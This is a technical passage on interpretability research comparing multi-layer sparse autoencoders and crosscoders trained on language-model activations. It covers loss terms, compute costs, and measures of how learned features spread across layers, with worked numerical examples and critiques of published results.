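The next choices are the number of latents in the dictionary and the number, k, that may be active on each vector. Researchers often give the width as an expansion factor, the number of latents divided by the dimension of the residual stream. Lawson and colleagues tried expansion factors from 1 to 256 and values of k from 16 to 512, and chose an expansion factor of 64 and a k of 32 as their defaults. For Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, that means 65,536 latents. Wider dictionaries and higher values of k generally lowered FVU, but at the last layer the widest dictionaries did worse.

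Lawson and colleagues attribute this exception to *dead latents*, which almost never activate, so they take up memory and computation without describing anything. They count a latent as dead if it has not activated in the last 10 million training tokens. In a multi-layer SAE, a latent counts as alive if it activates at any layer, so a low count of dead latents does not mean that every layer uses most of the dictionary.

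A latent that TopK never selects gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and can't recover by itself. Lawson and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary term to the loss, a method they took from earlier work on single-layer SAEs:

loss = FVU + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

Here e = x − x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction error, and ê is a reconstruction of e that uses only the dead latents with the highest scores. Reconstructing e this way gives those latents a gradient, which can make them useful.

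The auxiliary term is a plain squared error, so it reintroduces the problem of scale. In dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a rise in dead latents coincided with a lower auxiliary loss and a higher FVU at the last layer. Lawson and colleagues suspect this happens because the last layer's vectors are longer. An average over all layers can hide such a failure, which is a good reason to check each layer's reconstruction separately.

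### What a crosscoder's penalty charges for

Lawson and colleagues reset every decoder vector to length one after each training step. A crosscoder's decoder vectors have to vary in length, which would reopen the loophole of pairing small activations with long decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues close it by multiplying each latent's activation z by the sum of its decoder lengths over the n layers:

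cost of one latent = λz (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + … + ‖dₙ‖)

The alternative is to treat the latent's decoder vectors as one long vector and use the length of that, its joint norm:

cost of one latent = λz √(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖² + … + ‖dₙ‖²)

When λ and z both equal 1, a latent with decoder lengths 3 and 4 at two layers has a penalty of 7 under the sum and 5 under the joint norm. Two separate latents, one for each layer, would have a total penalty of 3 + 4 = 7 under either rule. The joint norm therefore penalises one latent that describes both layers less than two separate latents, while the sum penalises them equally. The difference grows with the number of layers. A latent with decoder length 1 at each of 18 layers has a penalty of 18 under the sum but only about 4.2 under the joint norm.

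The sum penalises a latent separately at each layer where it is used, so it measures how sparsely the dictionary describes each layer. This makes a crosscoder's loss directly comparable with the combined loss of separate SAEs, and Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. The joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model. They suggest the joint norm for work that needs neither the comparison with SAEs nor latents specific to particular layers. However, the sum can make latents look layer-specific even when the underlying features are not.

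A TopK crosscoder has no penalty of either kind. It counts each active latent once, however many layers the latent helps to reconstruct.

Because the decoder lengths are free to change, their starting values can matter. According to the replication post, one of the team found that training crosscoders on several layers was "quite sensitive" to the initial length of the decoder vectors, but the post gives no measurements. The team used an initial length of 0.08 for its own crosscoder, which compared two models at a single layer, and did not tune the value. A starting length that works for two sets of activations may not work for eighteen, because the encoder adds up contributions from all of them.

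### How well one multi-layer SAE reconstructs each layer

Lawson and colleagues tested their default dictionaries on a million tokens held out from training. The table gives FVU and the rise in prediction loss caused by the reconstructions.

| Model | FVU | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.095 | 0.404 |
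| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

On the Pythia models, FVU stayed between 0.081 and 0.106, even though the largest has twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. Loss increased enough that the typical probability the Pythia models gave to the correct token fell to between 57% and 67% of its former value. The Gemma dictionary improved more slowly during training than the others, so Lawson and colleagues continued training it to about 2.5 billion tokens, but its loss increase was still the largest.

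Pooling layers seems to add little reconstruction error, since the multi-layer SAEs roughly matched per-layer SAEs on the three smallest Pythia models. Lawson and colleagues used the same expansion factor and the same k for both kinds, and tested each per-layer SAE on every layer. Each did best on its own layer, and the multi-layer SAE's results varied less between layers than those of any one per-layer SAE. On Pythia-410M, the multi-layer SAE had 65,536 latents, while the 23 per-layer SAEs in the comparison had about 1.5 million between them. But a different set of 32 latents could be active at every layer, so the multi-layer SAE's reconstructions didn't depend on latents that persisted across layers.

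Even for one model, FVU and the loss increase can move in opposite directions. With a tuned lens, FVU on Pythia-410M improved from 0.081 to 0.073, but the loss increase doubled from 0.414 to 0.827. On Pythia-160M, prediction loss fell by 0.080, so the model predicted slightly better from the reconstructions than from its own activations. One reason for the mismatch is that Lawson and colleagues computed FVU on the transformed vectors, but had to undo the transformation before passing the reconstruction back to the model. An error that is small in the transformed vectors may be large once the transformation is undone. A low FVU may also show little more than that PC1 was reconstructed accurately, so Delisle and Tan leave PC1 out when they score their crosscoders for pairs of layers.

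### Compute and the number of latents

A fair comparison between pooled and per-layer dictionaries has to hold something equal, and the result depends largely on what that is. Suppose the model has L layers and d dimensions. For one vector, an SAE with F latents needs about Fd multiplications in the encoder and another Fd in the decoder. A crosscoder with F latents does this for every layer, so it needs about 2LFd multiplications per token. The table gives counts for the other options, calculated the same way. These counts ignore offsets and assume a plain implementation that also multiplies by inactive latents.

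| Dictionary for L layers | Latents in total | Weights | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crosscoder with F latents | F | 2LFd | 2LFd |
| One multi-layer SAE with F latents | F | 2Fd | 2LFd |
| L SAEs with F latents each | LF | 2LFd | 2LFd |
| L SAEs with F/L latents each | F | 2Fd | 2Fd |

For the same number of training tokens, a crosscoder with F latents therefore takes as much compute to train as L SAEs with F latents each, and L times as much as L SAEs with F latents in total. Pooling reduces the number of latents a person has to look through, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. Training multi-layer SAEs is still practical for small models. Lawson and colleagues trained most of theirs in 12 to 24 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and the largest took up to three days on a data-centre one.

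Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with per-layer SAEs on their 18-layer model, both by total number of latents and by training compute. They varied the number of latents and the length of training to find the best loss at each compute budget. The loss was squared error plus the sum form of the penalty, added up over all layers. The crosscoder did better than the SAEs for the same total number of latents, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

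Each crosscoder latent takes as much compute to train as 18 SAE latents, so if the crosscoder needed only twice as much compute as the SAEs, it must have used far fewer latents. If the training runs were equally long, it would have used about a ninth as many. The sum penalty is no lower when layers share a latent, so the saving must come from covering several layers with one latent. Lindsey and colleagues take this as evidence that layers share a good deal of linearly correlated structure, but they do not claim that the model uses it.

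In a third comparison, they counted an active latent only once for the whole model. A feature that persists through all 18 layers adds 1 to the crosscoder's L0, but 18 to the combined L0 of separate SAEs. The crosscoder had a much better trade-off between this L0 and squared error, even at equal compute. This comparison is the most relevant for someone who wants a short description of everything a token passes through, though per-layer SAEs are the better choice for reconstructing one particular layer.

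Weakly causal crosscoders were slightly more compute-efficient than acausal ones but slightly less so than per-layer SAEs. Their decoder uses the most compute. Code that skips inactive latents would reduce this, and Lindsey and colleagues think it might make weakly causal crosscoders more compute-efficient than per-layer SAEs.

### Why another comparison found crosscoders worse

*fmxcoders* reports much less favourable results for standard crosscoders, which it compares with SAEs on four models. Every dictionary had 16,384 latents and used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch. The number of active latents can therefore differ between tokens, but it averages 64 per token. Each crosscoder covered eight middle layers.

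*fmxcoders* takes its SAE settings from *PolySAE*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on one layer of each model. Their scores for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs are identical to the *fmxcoders* baseline on every probing task, so the baseline is a single SAE per model, not an average over the crosscoder's eight layers. In the table, each pair gives the SAE's result first. FVU is one minus the explained variance that *fmxcoders* reports.

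| Model | SAE's layer | Crosscoder's layers | Squared error | FVU | Probing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 8 | 2–9 | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.074 / 0.130 | 65.7 / 67.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 15 | 8–15 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.008 / 0.014 | 65.0 / 47.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 | 8–15 | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.022 / 0.031 | 64.6 / 47.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19 | 9–16 | 1.58 / 3.29 | 0.130 / 0.219 | 64.8 / 51.2 |

The doubled error on Gemma stands out most, but the SAE's layer there is not one the crosscoder covered, so the two errors were measured on different activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) adjusts for differences in variance, and the gap it shows is more consistent across models. The crosscoder's FVU was between 1.4 and 1.8 times the SAE's on all four.

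Much of this is to be expected from the set-up. At any one layer, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations from about 64 of their 16,384 latents. The SAE's 64 can be the best ones for its layer, but the crosscoder has to use the same latents, with the same activations, at all eight layers. Training a separate SAE for each layer would take the same compute as training the crosscoder, but would give 131,072 latents in total, with 512 active per token. The crosscoder's one advantage is that its encoder can also read the other layers.

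*fmxcoders* therefore measures how well each dictionary reconstructs a layer at equal compute per layer, and Lindsey and colleagues also found that SAEs do better for the same compute. They found that crosscoders do better for the same total number of latents. Testing that here would require eight SAEs with 2,048 latents and 8 active latents each, which *fmxcoders* does not include. Such small SAEs would almost certainly reconstruct worse than the ones in the table, since Lawson and colleagues found that FVU generally rises when either width or k falls, but it is unknown whether they would do worse than the crosscoder. In the existing results, the crosscoder describes eight layers with an eighth as many active latents as eight SAEs would need, and some researchers would gladly accept a higher FVU in exchange.

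An earlier comparison has a similar imbalance. When Shi and colleagues tested RouteSAE, their crosscoder had a normalised error of about 0.35, compared with 0.15 for a TopK SAE on one layer at the same L0. They warn that these numbers are not directly comparable, because the crosscoder has to reconstruct activations from several layers, which are more varied and harder to reconstruct. RouteSAE also draws on several layers and had an error of only about 0.18, but like the TopK SAE, it reconstructs just one layer's vector per token.

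The different budgets do not explain the whole shortfall in *fmxcoders*, though. A modified crosscoder in the same paper, with the same number of latents, the same sparsity and about as many weights, nearly matched or exceeded the SAE's explained variance on all four models. A budget of 64 latents for eight layers was therefore evidently large enough, but the standard crosscoder used it poorly. This may be partly due to training. Each result comes from a single run, all the crosscoders had the same optimiser settings, and the replication post's warning about initial decoder lengths suggests that poor initialisation can harm a standard crosscoder's performance. More runs with several initial decoder lengths would test this.

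Activation scale may also have contributed. *fmxcoders* describes no per-layer normalisation and trains on raw squared error. On Pythia-410M, its standard crosscoder explained 98.6% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions was 0.870, compared with 0.936 for the SAE. This can happen when a minority of long vectors accounts for most of the variance. If the crosscoder reconstructs those vectors well and the rest badly, explained variance stays high but average cosine similarity falls. However, missing normalisation can't explain why the modified crosscoder did better, because both crosscoders were trained on the same data with the same reconstruction loss.

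### What the probing scores add

Probing tests whether individual latents track properties that people have labelled. The researchers used six classification datasets, with labels including news topics, programming languages and the sentiment of product reviews. For each task, they picked the latent that best separated the classes and scored it by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples that are identified. On GPT-2 Small, the crosscoder scored about two points higher than the SAE, even though its reconstructions were worse. On the other three models, it scored 14 to 18 points lower.

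The different budgets are a weaker explanation here. Both dictionaries had 16,384 latents to choose from, and a topic such as sport should be detectable at many of the middle layers, so a crosscoder would need only one latent for it. With the same budget, the modified crosscoder also scored higher than the SAE on every model. The low scores therefore seem to reflect a real weakness of the standard crosscoders in this experiment.

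It is harder to say how far the weakness extends to other crosscoders, because all those in *fmxcoders* used BatchTopK and single-latent probing is sensitive to details of training. For ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B, Koromilas and colleagues report an average F1 of 75.9 with TopK and 64.6 with BatchTopK, although the squared errors were almost the same (0.23 and 0.22). Changing only the sparsity rule changed the score by 11 points, almost as much as the gap between the SAEs and the crosscoders.

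The paper also uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart a latent's activations are for the two classes. This is the average amount by which one set of activations would have to shift to match the other. For the standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M, the distance rounds to zero on five of the six tasks. A small distance does not necessarily mean poor separation, because it also depends on the scale of the activations, which nothing in these crosscoders fixes. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector would halve the distance but leave the reconstructions unchanged. F1 does not depend on scale in this way, so it is the better evidence that the latents separated the classes poorly.

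## Measuring where features fire when each layer is a separate example

A dictionary can reconstruct every layer well and still use different latents at each one. Researchers can check this in a multi-layer SAE by recording, for each token, the layers at which each latent is active, or *fires*.

### Early and late features in BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, were the first to fit a single dictionary to all the layers of a language model. They used BERT, which has 12 layers and reads the text on both sides of each token. They used an optimisation procedure rather than an encoder to find, under an L1 penalty, a few non-negative activations that reconstruct each vector. For each latent and layer, they computed an *importance score*, the average of the latent's 1,000 largest activations at that layer, and plotted it against depth.

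Latents whose score peaked early mostly distinguished the senses of a word. One responded to "left", and at layer 0 its average activation was no higher for the verb ("he left his family") than for other uses ("the left hand"). By layer 4, it was so much higher for the verb that a classifier using only this latent reached an F1 of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

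Latents that peaked after layer 6 responded to patterns spanning several words. One marked unit conversions, such as inches followed by centimetres in brackets. Of its 200 strongest activations at each layer, none had this pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Other late latents responded to longer stretches of text, such as the opening of a biography or any passage that repeats itself. Yun and colleagues call these high-level and the shorter patterns mid-level. Depth distinguished both kinds from word senses, but the two had similar curves, so the researchers had to separate them by hand.

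Because the curves were also smooth, Yun and colleagues concluded that a strong early feature stays in the model to the end, with gradually declining weight. The importance score can't support this, because it is based on the 1,000 strongest tokens at each layer, selected separately. A latent with high scores at layers 3 and 8 may be firing on entirely different tokens at each, and may not even mean the same thing. For example, brackets and numbers were enough to activate the unit-conversion latent at layers 4 and 6.

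### A distribution over layers for each token

Lawson and colleagues follow each token separately. On every token where a latent fires at all, they divide its activation at each layer by its total over the n layers:

p(l) = zₗ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

This is a probability distribution over layers. Its variance is zero if the latent fires at a single layer, and grows as the latent's activity spreads to layers further apart. Averaging these distributions over all the tokens on which the latent fires gives the latent's pooled distribution, which has its own variance. Each of these tokens counts equally, however weakly the latent fires on it.

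With L for the layer, J for the latent, T for the token and E for an average, the two ratios are

pooled ratio = E[Var(L | J)] / Var(L)

per-token ratio = E[Var(L | J, T)] / E[Var(L | J)]

The pooled ratio is the variance in a typical latent's firing layer over all its tokens, divided by the variance for all latents together. It would be 0% if every latent fired at only one layer and 100% if all latents had the same average layer. The per-token ratio is the share of a latent's pooled variance that is present within single tokens. The rest comes from the latent firing at different layers on different tokens.

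Suppose a latent in a 6-layer model fires on two tokens, only at layer 2 on the first and only at layer 5 on the second. Its variance on each token is 0. In the pooled distribution, half the activity is at layer 2 and half at layer 5. The mean is 3.5 and each layer is 1.5 from the mean, so the pooled variance is 1.5² = 2.25. This is 77% of the variance of a uniform distribution over six layers, which is (6² − 1)/12 = 2.92. Lawson and colleagues instead divide by the measured variance of all latents together, which would be 2.92 only if the overall activity were even across the layers. The table compares this latent with two others.

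| Where the latent fires | Variance on one token | Pooled variance | Pooled variance relative to a uniform spread | Per-token share of pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 on one token, layer 5 on the other | 0 | 2.25 | 77% | 0% |
| Layers 2 to 5 equally, on both tokens | 1.25 | 1.25 | 43% | 100% |
| Layer 3 only, on both tokens | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

Only the second latent persists from layer to layer, but it has a lower pooled variance than the first. A high pooled ratio therefore can't show whether a latent persists unless the per-token ratio is also known.

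### Wide spread over many tokens, narrow spread on one

Because the residual stream carries information forward, Lawson and colleagues expected latents that became active at one layer to stay active at later ones. Their measurements over 10 million tokens contradicted this. The pooled ratio was between 54% and 88%, depending on the model, but the per-token ratio was only about 1% to 10%. A typical latent fires within a narrow range of layers on any one token, but at very different depths on different tokens.

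Different starting layers alone would not produce such low per-token ratios. If every latent in a 24-layer model switched on at a random layer, chosen anew for each token, and then stayed on at constant strength, the per-token ratio would still be about 59%.

It is less clear that latents usually fire at just one layer, which Lawson and colleagues conclude from plots for a single short prompt. In a deep model, the ratio can be small even if latents fire at several neighbouring layers. If overall activity is even across 24 layers, the total variance is 47.9. With a pooled ratio of 70% and a per-token ratio of 5%, the average variance on one token is 47.9 × 0.70 × 0.05, or about 1.7. This is between the variance of a latent that fires equally at four neighbouring layers (1.25) and that of one that fires equally at five (2). The same average would result if about 96% of latents fired at one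 layer and the rest fired evenly at all 24. In a 6-layer model, the same ratios give a variance of only 0.1, less than half that of a latent firing equally at two neighbouring layers, so the single-layer description is much safer there.

Differences between the latents' average layers account for between 12% and 46% of the total variance in where latents fire, which is the share the pooled ratio leaves out. Sorting latents into early and late ones therefore captures less than half of that variance. The pooled ratio tended to be higher in larger models, so average depth describes their latents even less well.

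### Correcting the directions with a tuned lens

A latent in a multi-layer SAE has a fixed direction, so it can stop firing just because its feature's direction changes between layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduces the tuned lens, a method for reading a model's provisional prediction at each layer. The simplest way to do this is to take the model's final readout, which turns the last layer's vector into next-token probabilities, and apply it to an earlier layer's vector. This often fails, partly because the layers represent features differently. The tuned lens therefore first applies a transformation to the earlier vector, trained so that the readout gives nearly the same probabilities as the model's actual output.

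If changing directions were the main reason latents stop firing, the lens should have made them fire at more layers. Lawson and colleagues expected the pooled spread to grow, but the pooled ratio fell to between 37% and 41% and varied little with dictionary width. The per-token ratio rose but stayed below about 12%.

Part of that rise is arithmetic, because the per-token ratio divides by the pooled variance. If the pooled ratio falls from 70% to 39% and the variance on single tokens stays the same share of the total, a per-token ratio of 5% becomes 9%. The plots for a single prompt also show latents firing at somewhat more layers with the lens, so there was probably a modest real increase too.

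The fall in the pooled ratio is harder to explain. Perhaps some latents combine unrelated features that happen to have the same direction at different depths without the lens, and the lens moves these features apart. Lawson and colleagues did not test this.

The lens also corrects drift only imperfectly. It is trained only to match the final prediction, so training does little to realign a feature that later layers use for something else. The implementation adds the learned map to the original vector and penalises large weights in the map, so directions stay roughly the same unless changing them improves the prediction. The small effect of the lens is therefore evidence against drift in the directions that matter most for predicting the next token, but much weaker evidence against drift in other directions.

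### Other measures of spread

Variance depends on how far apart the layers are. Lawson and colleagues also tried two measures that ignore distance. The first is the fraction of the model's layers at which a latent fires on more than 10,000 of the 10 million tokens. The second is the entropy of the pooled distribution, which is 0 when all activity is at one layer and ln n when it is spread evenly across n layers. They divide it by ln n to compare models of different depths.

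A latent that fires equally at layers 0 and 5 has a variance of 6.25, while one that fires equally at layers 2, 3 and 4 has a variance of 0.67. But the second latent has the wider spread by the other two measures, with three active layers instead of two and an entropy of 1.10 instead of 0.69. The measures also give conflicting results on real dictionaries.

| Measure | In larger Pythia models | In wider dictionaries |
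|---|---|---|
| Pooled variance ratio | Broadly rises | Rises |
| Share of layers above the 10,000-token threshold | Falls, or shows no clear trend | Falls |
| Entropy | Rises slightly | Falls |

Lawson and colleagues write in their text that the share of active layers falls with model size, but in the plot's caption that it shows no clear trend. Either way, the threshold makes the comparison unfair. With k = 32, the 10 million tokens give 320 million activations at each layer. The dictionary for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, so each latent fires on about 9,800 tokens per layer on average, just under the threshold. For Pythia-1.4B, the same expansion factor gives 131,072 latents and an average of about 2,400 tokens. Latents in the larger dictionary would therefore pass the threshold at fewer layers even if their layer profiles were identical to those in the smaller one. The same problem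 affects comparisons between dictionaries of different widths for one model.

The disagreement between entropy and the variance ratio about width is more interesting, because entropy does not depend on a threshold. Latents in a wide dictionary may fire at fewer layers that lie further apart, which would lower the entropy and raise the variance. But the trend in variance may be unreliable. In an earlier version of the study, which gave more weight to strongly activating tokens, the average standard deviation over layers fell slightly as the dictionary grew, except at the largest size. The available results do not settle whether a wider dictionary makes latents more specific to particular layers.

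### Whether the dictionary contains copies

A multi-layer SAE could also produce narrow layer profiles by learning several near-copies of a latent, each for a different range of layers. Lawson and colleagues compared multi-layer SAEs with an artificial dictionary of noisy copies and found little sign of this. In the artificial dictionary, the noise on each copy is as large as the vector itself, so two copies share half their variance, which is why that dictionary's similarities peak at 0.5.

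A second artificial dictionary contains only unrelated random vectors. Their similarities follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The similarities between real latents came close to this distribution, but were slightly higher overall, with somewhat more pairs at the high end. On average, a latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour was 0.275 in Pythia-70M and 0.180 in Pythia-1.4B, compared with about 0.18 and 0.10 for the same numbers of random vectors. Real latents therefore have closer neighbours than random vectors would, but few have a neighbour similar enough to resemble a noisy copy.

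The comparison covers all pairs of latents, whatever layers they fire at. The most important pairs have similar directions but different layer profiles, and Lawson and colleagues do not report how many of the few similar pairs have different profiles.

### Why a latent stops firing

Lawson and colleagues emphasise feature drift as the explanation, perhaps together with larger changes to the residual stream at later layers. Several other measurements, including the crosscoder results of Lindsey and colleagues, confirm that directions change with depth. In Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance matrix of the vectors, which summarises how they vary, differed more between layers that were further apart. The change was smooth once they removed two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4. Yet a lens trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, so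 drift from one layer to the next seems mild for directions that affect the prediction.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared decoder vectors between separate SAEs for neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8% of the latents at layer 0 had no match at layer 1. At the next transition only 16.0% had no match, and at later ones between 60% and 70% of latents persisted. In Gemma 2 2B, 82.8% had no match at the first transition, 51.9% at the second and fewer than 5% after that. Cho and colleagues link the early mismatch to the point where attention starts to move information between tokens. This explanation implies that their layer 0 in GPT-2 comes before any attention. If so, the multi-layer SAEs never covered that first transition, because Lawson and colleagues left out the input embeddings.

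These results show only that SAE dictionaries at neighbouring layers contain similar directions. A match required a cosine similarity of 0.3, which allows an angle of up to 73 degrees. The comparison was also between whole dictionaries, so matching features could fire on different tokens. Some of the missing matches may be due to randomness in SAE training.

The pooled ratio is stronger evidence that drift is not the whole explanation. If a feature's direction depended only on the layer, the latent for that direction would fire at the same few layers on every token, like the third latent in the 6-layer example. Pooled ratios of 54% to 88% rule this out as a general pattern. Drift could still explain why a latent stops firing, but something else must make it fire at different depths on different tokens. The model might compute a feature earlier in some contexts than in others, or the latent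 might represent unrelated features at different depths.

Competition for the k slots could explain both observations. TopK keeps only the 32 largest latents at each layer, so a latent can drop out even if its feature hasn't changed. Suppose a feature contributes 3 units to a vector of length 10, and later layers increase the length to 40 without changing that contribution. Lawson and colleagues rescale the vectors before encoding them, so the feature's relative size falls from 30% to 7.5%, and 32 other latents may now be larger. The competing latents differ between tokens, so the layer at which the latent drops out would differ too.

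When Lawson and colleagues increased k, the entropy rose, and so did the share of active layers, up to a point. Competition would produce this result, but so would extra slots filled by weak latents that add little to the reconstruction. A more direct test would be to check a latent's score just after it stops firing. If the score is barely below the cut-off, competition is the likely cause, but if it has dropped to near zero, the vector no longer contains much in that latent's direction.

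The content of the vector may also really change. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) studied a case where they knew the correct content. They trained a five-layer transformer on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. Each sentence comes from a tree of hidden symbols, in which fixed rules replace every symbol with two symbols at the next level down. A symbol one level above the tokens determines two tokens, its parent determines four, and so on. They then used linear regression to find which symbols each vector represents.

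At position 4, the vector represented the token at first, the symbol above tokens 3 and 4 after layer 1, and the symbol above all four tokens after layer 2. A latent for the intermediate symbol would fire at only one layer at that position, even without drift or competition. Position 1 represented the same token at every layer, because the model cannot use later tokens and there are no earlier ones to combine with it. The symbol above tokens 1 and 2 appeared at position 2 after layer 1, but at position 3 only after layer 2. Even in this simple model, the depth at which a variable appears depends on the token's position.

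This matches the narrow spread on single tokens and wide spread over many that Lawson and colleagues observed. However, natural text has no such neat tree, and even in the artificial case, layers corresponded to levels less cleanly from layer 3 onwards, where some symbols remained after their first appearance. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore show that replacement can produce this pattern, but not how much of it replacement explains in a model like Pythia.

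Other evidence limits how complete the replacement can be. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) predicted later residual stream vectors from earlier ones, using a single matrix and offset for each pair of layers. This explained a large fraction of the variance for layers six apart in Pythia-1.4B and four to eight apart in Gemma 2 9B, though less as the gap grew. Much of a later vector is therefore a linear re-encoding of an earlier one. But a few directions can account for most of the variance, so many smaller features could still appear or disappear between layers. The prediction also works when new content reliably accompanies old content, as "fishing" accompanied "Icelandic" in the earlier example.

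The measurements so far therefore rule out latents that switch on and stay on, as well as drift as the sole cause of the pattern. They do not separate competition from real changes in content, and drift may contribute to either. It would help to examine the scores below the cut-off and to compare the texts on which one latent fires at different layers. If a latent fires on contracts at layer 4 and on recipes at layer 15, its wide pooled spread reflects two features that share a direction. If it fires on contracts at both layers, the model probably represents the same feature at different depths in different contexts. Neither comparison would show whether the pattern depends on what the model has learned. Testing that would require the same measurements on an untrained model.

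## Measuring which layers a shared feature depends on

A crosscoder latent has only one activation per token, so researchers usually infer its layer profile from its decoder vectors, which show which layers' activations it helps reconstruct. But its encoder weights determine which layers its own activation is computed from, and these can be entirely different layers.

### Decoder lengths in an 18-layer model

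Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder lengths of 50 randomly chosen latents from their 18-layer crosscoder, dividing each latent's lengths by its largest so that every profile peaks at 1. Most latents were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side. The length sometimes dropped suddenly but often faded gradually, and many latents kept a substantial length at most or even all layers.

The sparsity penalty probably made these profiles look narrower than they should. Suppose a feature always has the same strength and contributes a vector of length s to one layer. If the latent reproduces a length u of it, the squared error is (s − u)² and the penalty is λu. Their sum is smallest at

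u = s − λ/2, or u = 0 if s is below λ/2

With λ = 1, true contributions of 3, 2, 1 and 0.4 at four layers become 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The third layer's contribution drops from 33% to 20% of the largest, and the fourth layer's disappears. The gradual fading therefore appeared even though the penalty makes fading look steeper. A penalty on the joint norm would shrink all four contributions by the same factor, so the profile would keep its shape.

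Gradual fading is equally consistent with several layers building a feature together and with layers amplifying a finished feature. Lindsey and colleagues think distinguishing the two would require circuit analysis. A decoder vector is also long wherever a layer's activity correlates with the latent, whatever the reason. If a latent merges two features that occur together, one at early layers and one at late layers, its profile of decoder lengths will span both.

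### How far the directions drift

In this crosscoder, a latent's decoder direction changes substantially across layers, even where its decoder vector stays long. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, the direction changes over about as many layers as the vector takes to shrink.

Concept directions also drift across layers when measured without a dictionary. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as formality. At each layer, the concept's direction is the difference between the average residual stream vectors of the two groups of sentences. Henry compared the directions at the start and end of a stretch of layers in which the separation between the groups peaks. Over 17 concepts and 29 models, the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have left it at about 0.97. Two random directions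 in 1,000 dimensions would average about 0.025 on the same measure. The concept directions were therefore much more alike than chance would predict but far from constant, as the crosscoder's decoder vectors also suggested.

Some of this change may come from one feature replacing another instead of a single feature's direction rotating. Formal and informal sentences differ in their words as well as their tone, so the difference between the groups might mostly reflect word choice at an early layer and formality at a later one. Henry estimates each layer's direction independently, and nothing in the method ensures that the directions at different layers represent the same feature.

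If directions drift this much, similar directions are a poor guide to which latents depend on one another. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on Pythia-160M's residual stream after layers 7 and 8 and on the output of layer 8's MLP. They looked for triples in which a layer-7 latent and an MLP latent together predict a layer-8 latent, then removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured how much the layer-8 latent changed. It changed by at least two of its standard deviations in 38,125 triples. In 88.0% of these, neither the layer-7 latent nor the MLP latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the layer-8 latent. In a partial test on Gemma 3 4B, the share was 53.6%.

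Most of the triples probably describe new features, not old ones that changed direction, so these percentages don't measure drift. The score that ranks the triples favours layer-8 latents that neither of the other two latents predicts alone. A feature that persists from layer 7 can be predicted from its layer-7 latent alone, so its triple scores low. High similarity was still informative. Among triples whose MLP and layer-8 latents had a similarity of at least 0.7, removing the MLP latent had a strong effect in 70.2%.

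### Before and after an MLP

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder around a single MLP. Its encoders read only the residual stream before the MLP, so a latent's activation can come only from there. The latents fall into three classes by decoder length: before only, shared and after only.

Lindsey and colleagues describe latents that appear only after the MLP as newly computed. To see what the MLP computes them from, they take the dot product of a new latent's encoder vector with the decoder vector of each latent present before the MLP, then multiply it by the earlier latent's activation. One new latent responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each of its inputs responds to one such word in particular contexts. They often saw this step from specific instances to a more abstract concept, but they call this observation anecdotal.

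The three classes may be less distinct in the model than in the plot. With λ = 1 in the earlier calculation, a feature that contributes 0.4 before the MLP and 3 after it gets decoder lengths of 0 and 2.5, so it looks newly computed even though the MLP only amplified it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *complete shrinkage* and reports it in a crosscoder that compares the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with the same layer of its chat version.

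Minder and colleagues also describe *latent decoupling*, in which other latents reconstruct the same feature in the second model. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones with the same decoder lengths. To detect both problems, they measured how well each apparently exclusive latent could explain the other model's activations. Most of the 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model in their L1 crosscoder had at least one of the problems. A crosscoder with BatchTopK, which doesn't directly penalise decoder length, showed very little of either.

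The MLP crosscoder uses the same kind of penalty, so some of its before-only and after-only latents are probably artefacts too, though not necessarily all of them. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues generated artificial activations for two models from features that were either shared by both or exclusive to one, and their crosscoder produced the same three peaks. Real classes and artefacts can therefore give similar plots. Repeating the MLP experiment with BatchTopK would show how many of the before-only and after-only latents depend on the penalty.

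### Norm coherence and functional coherence

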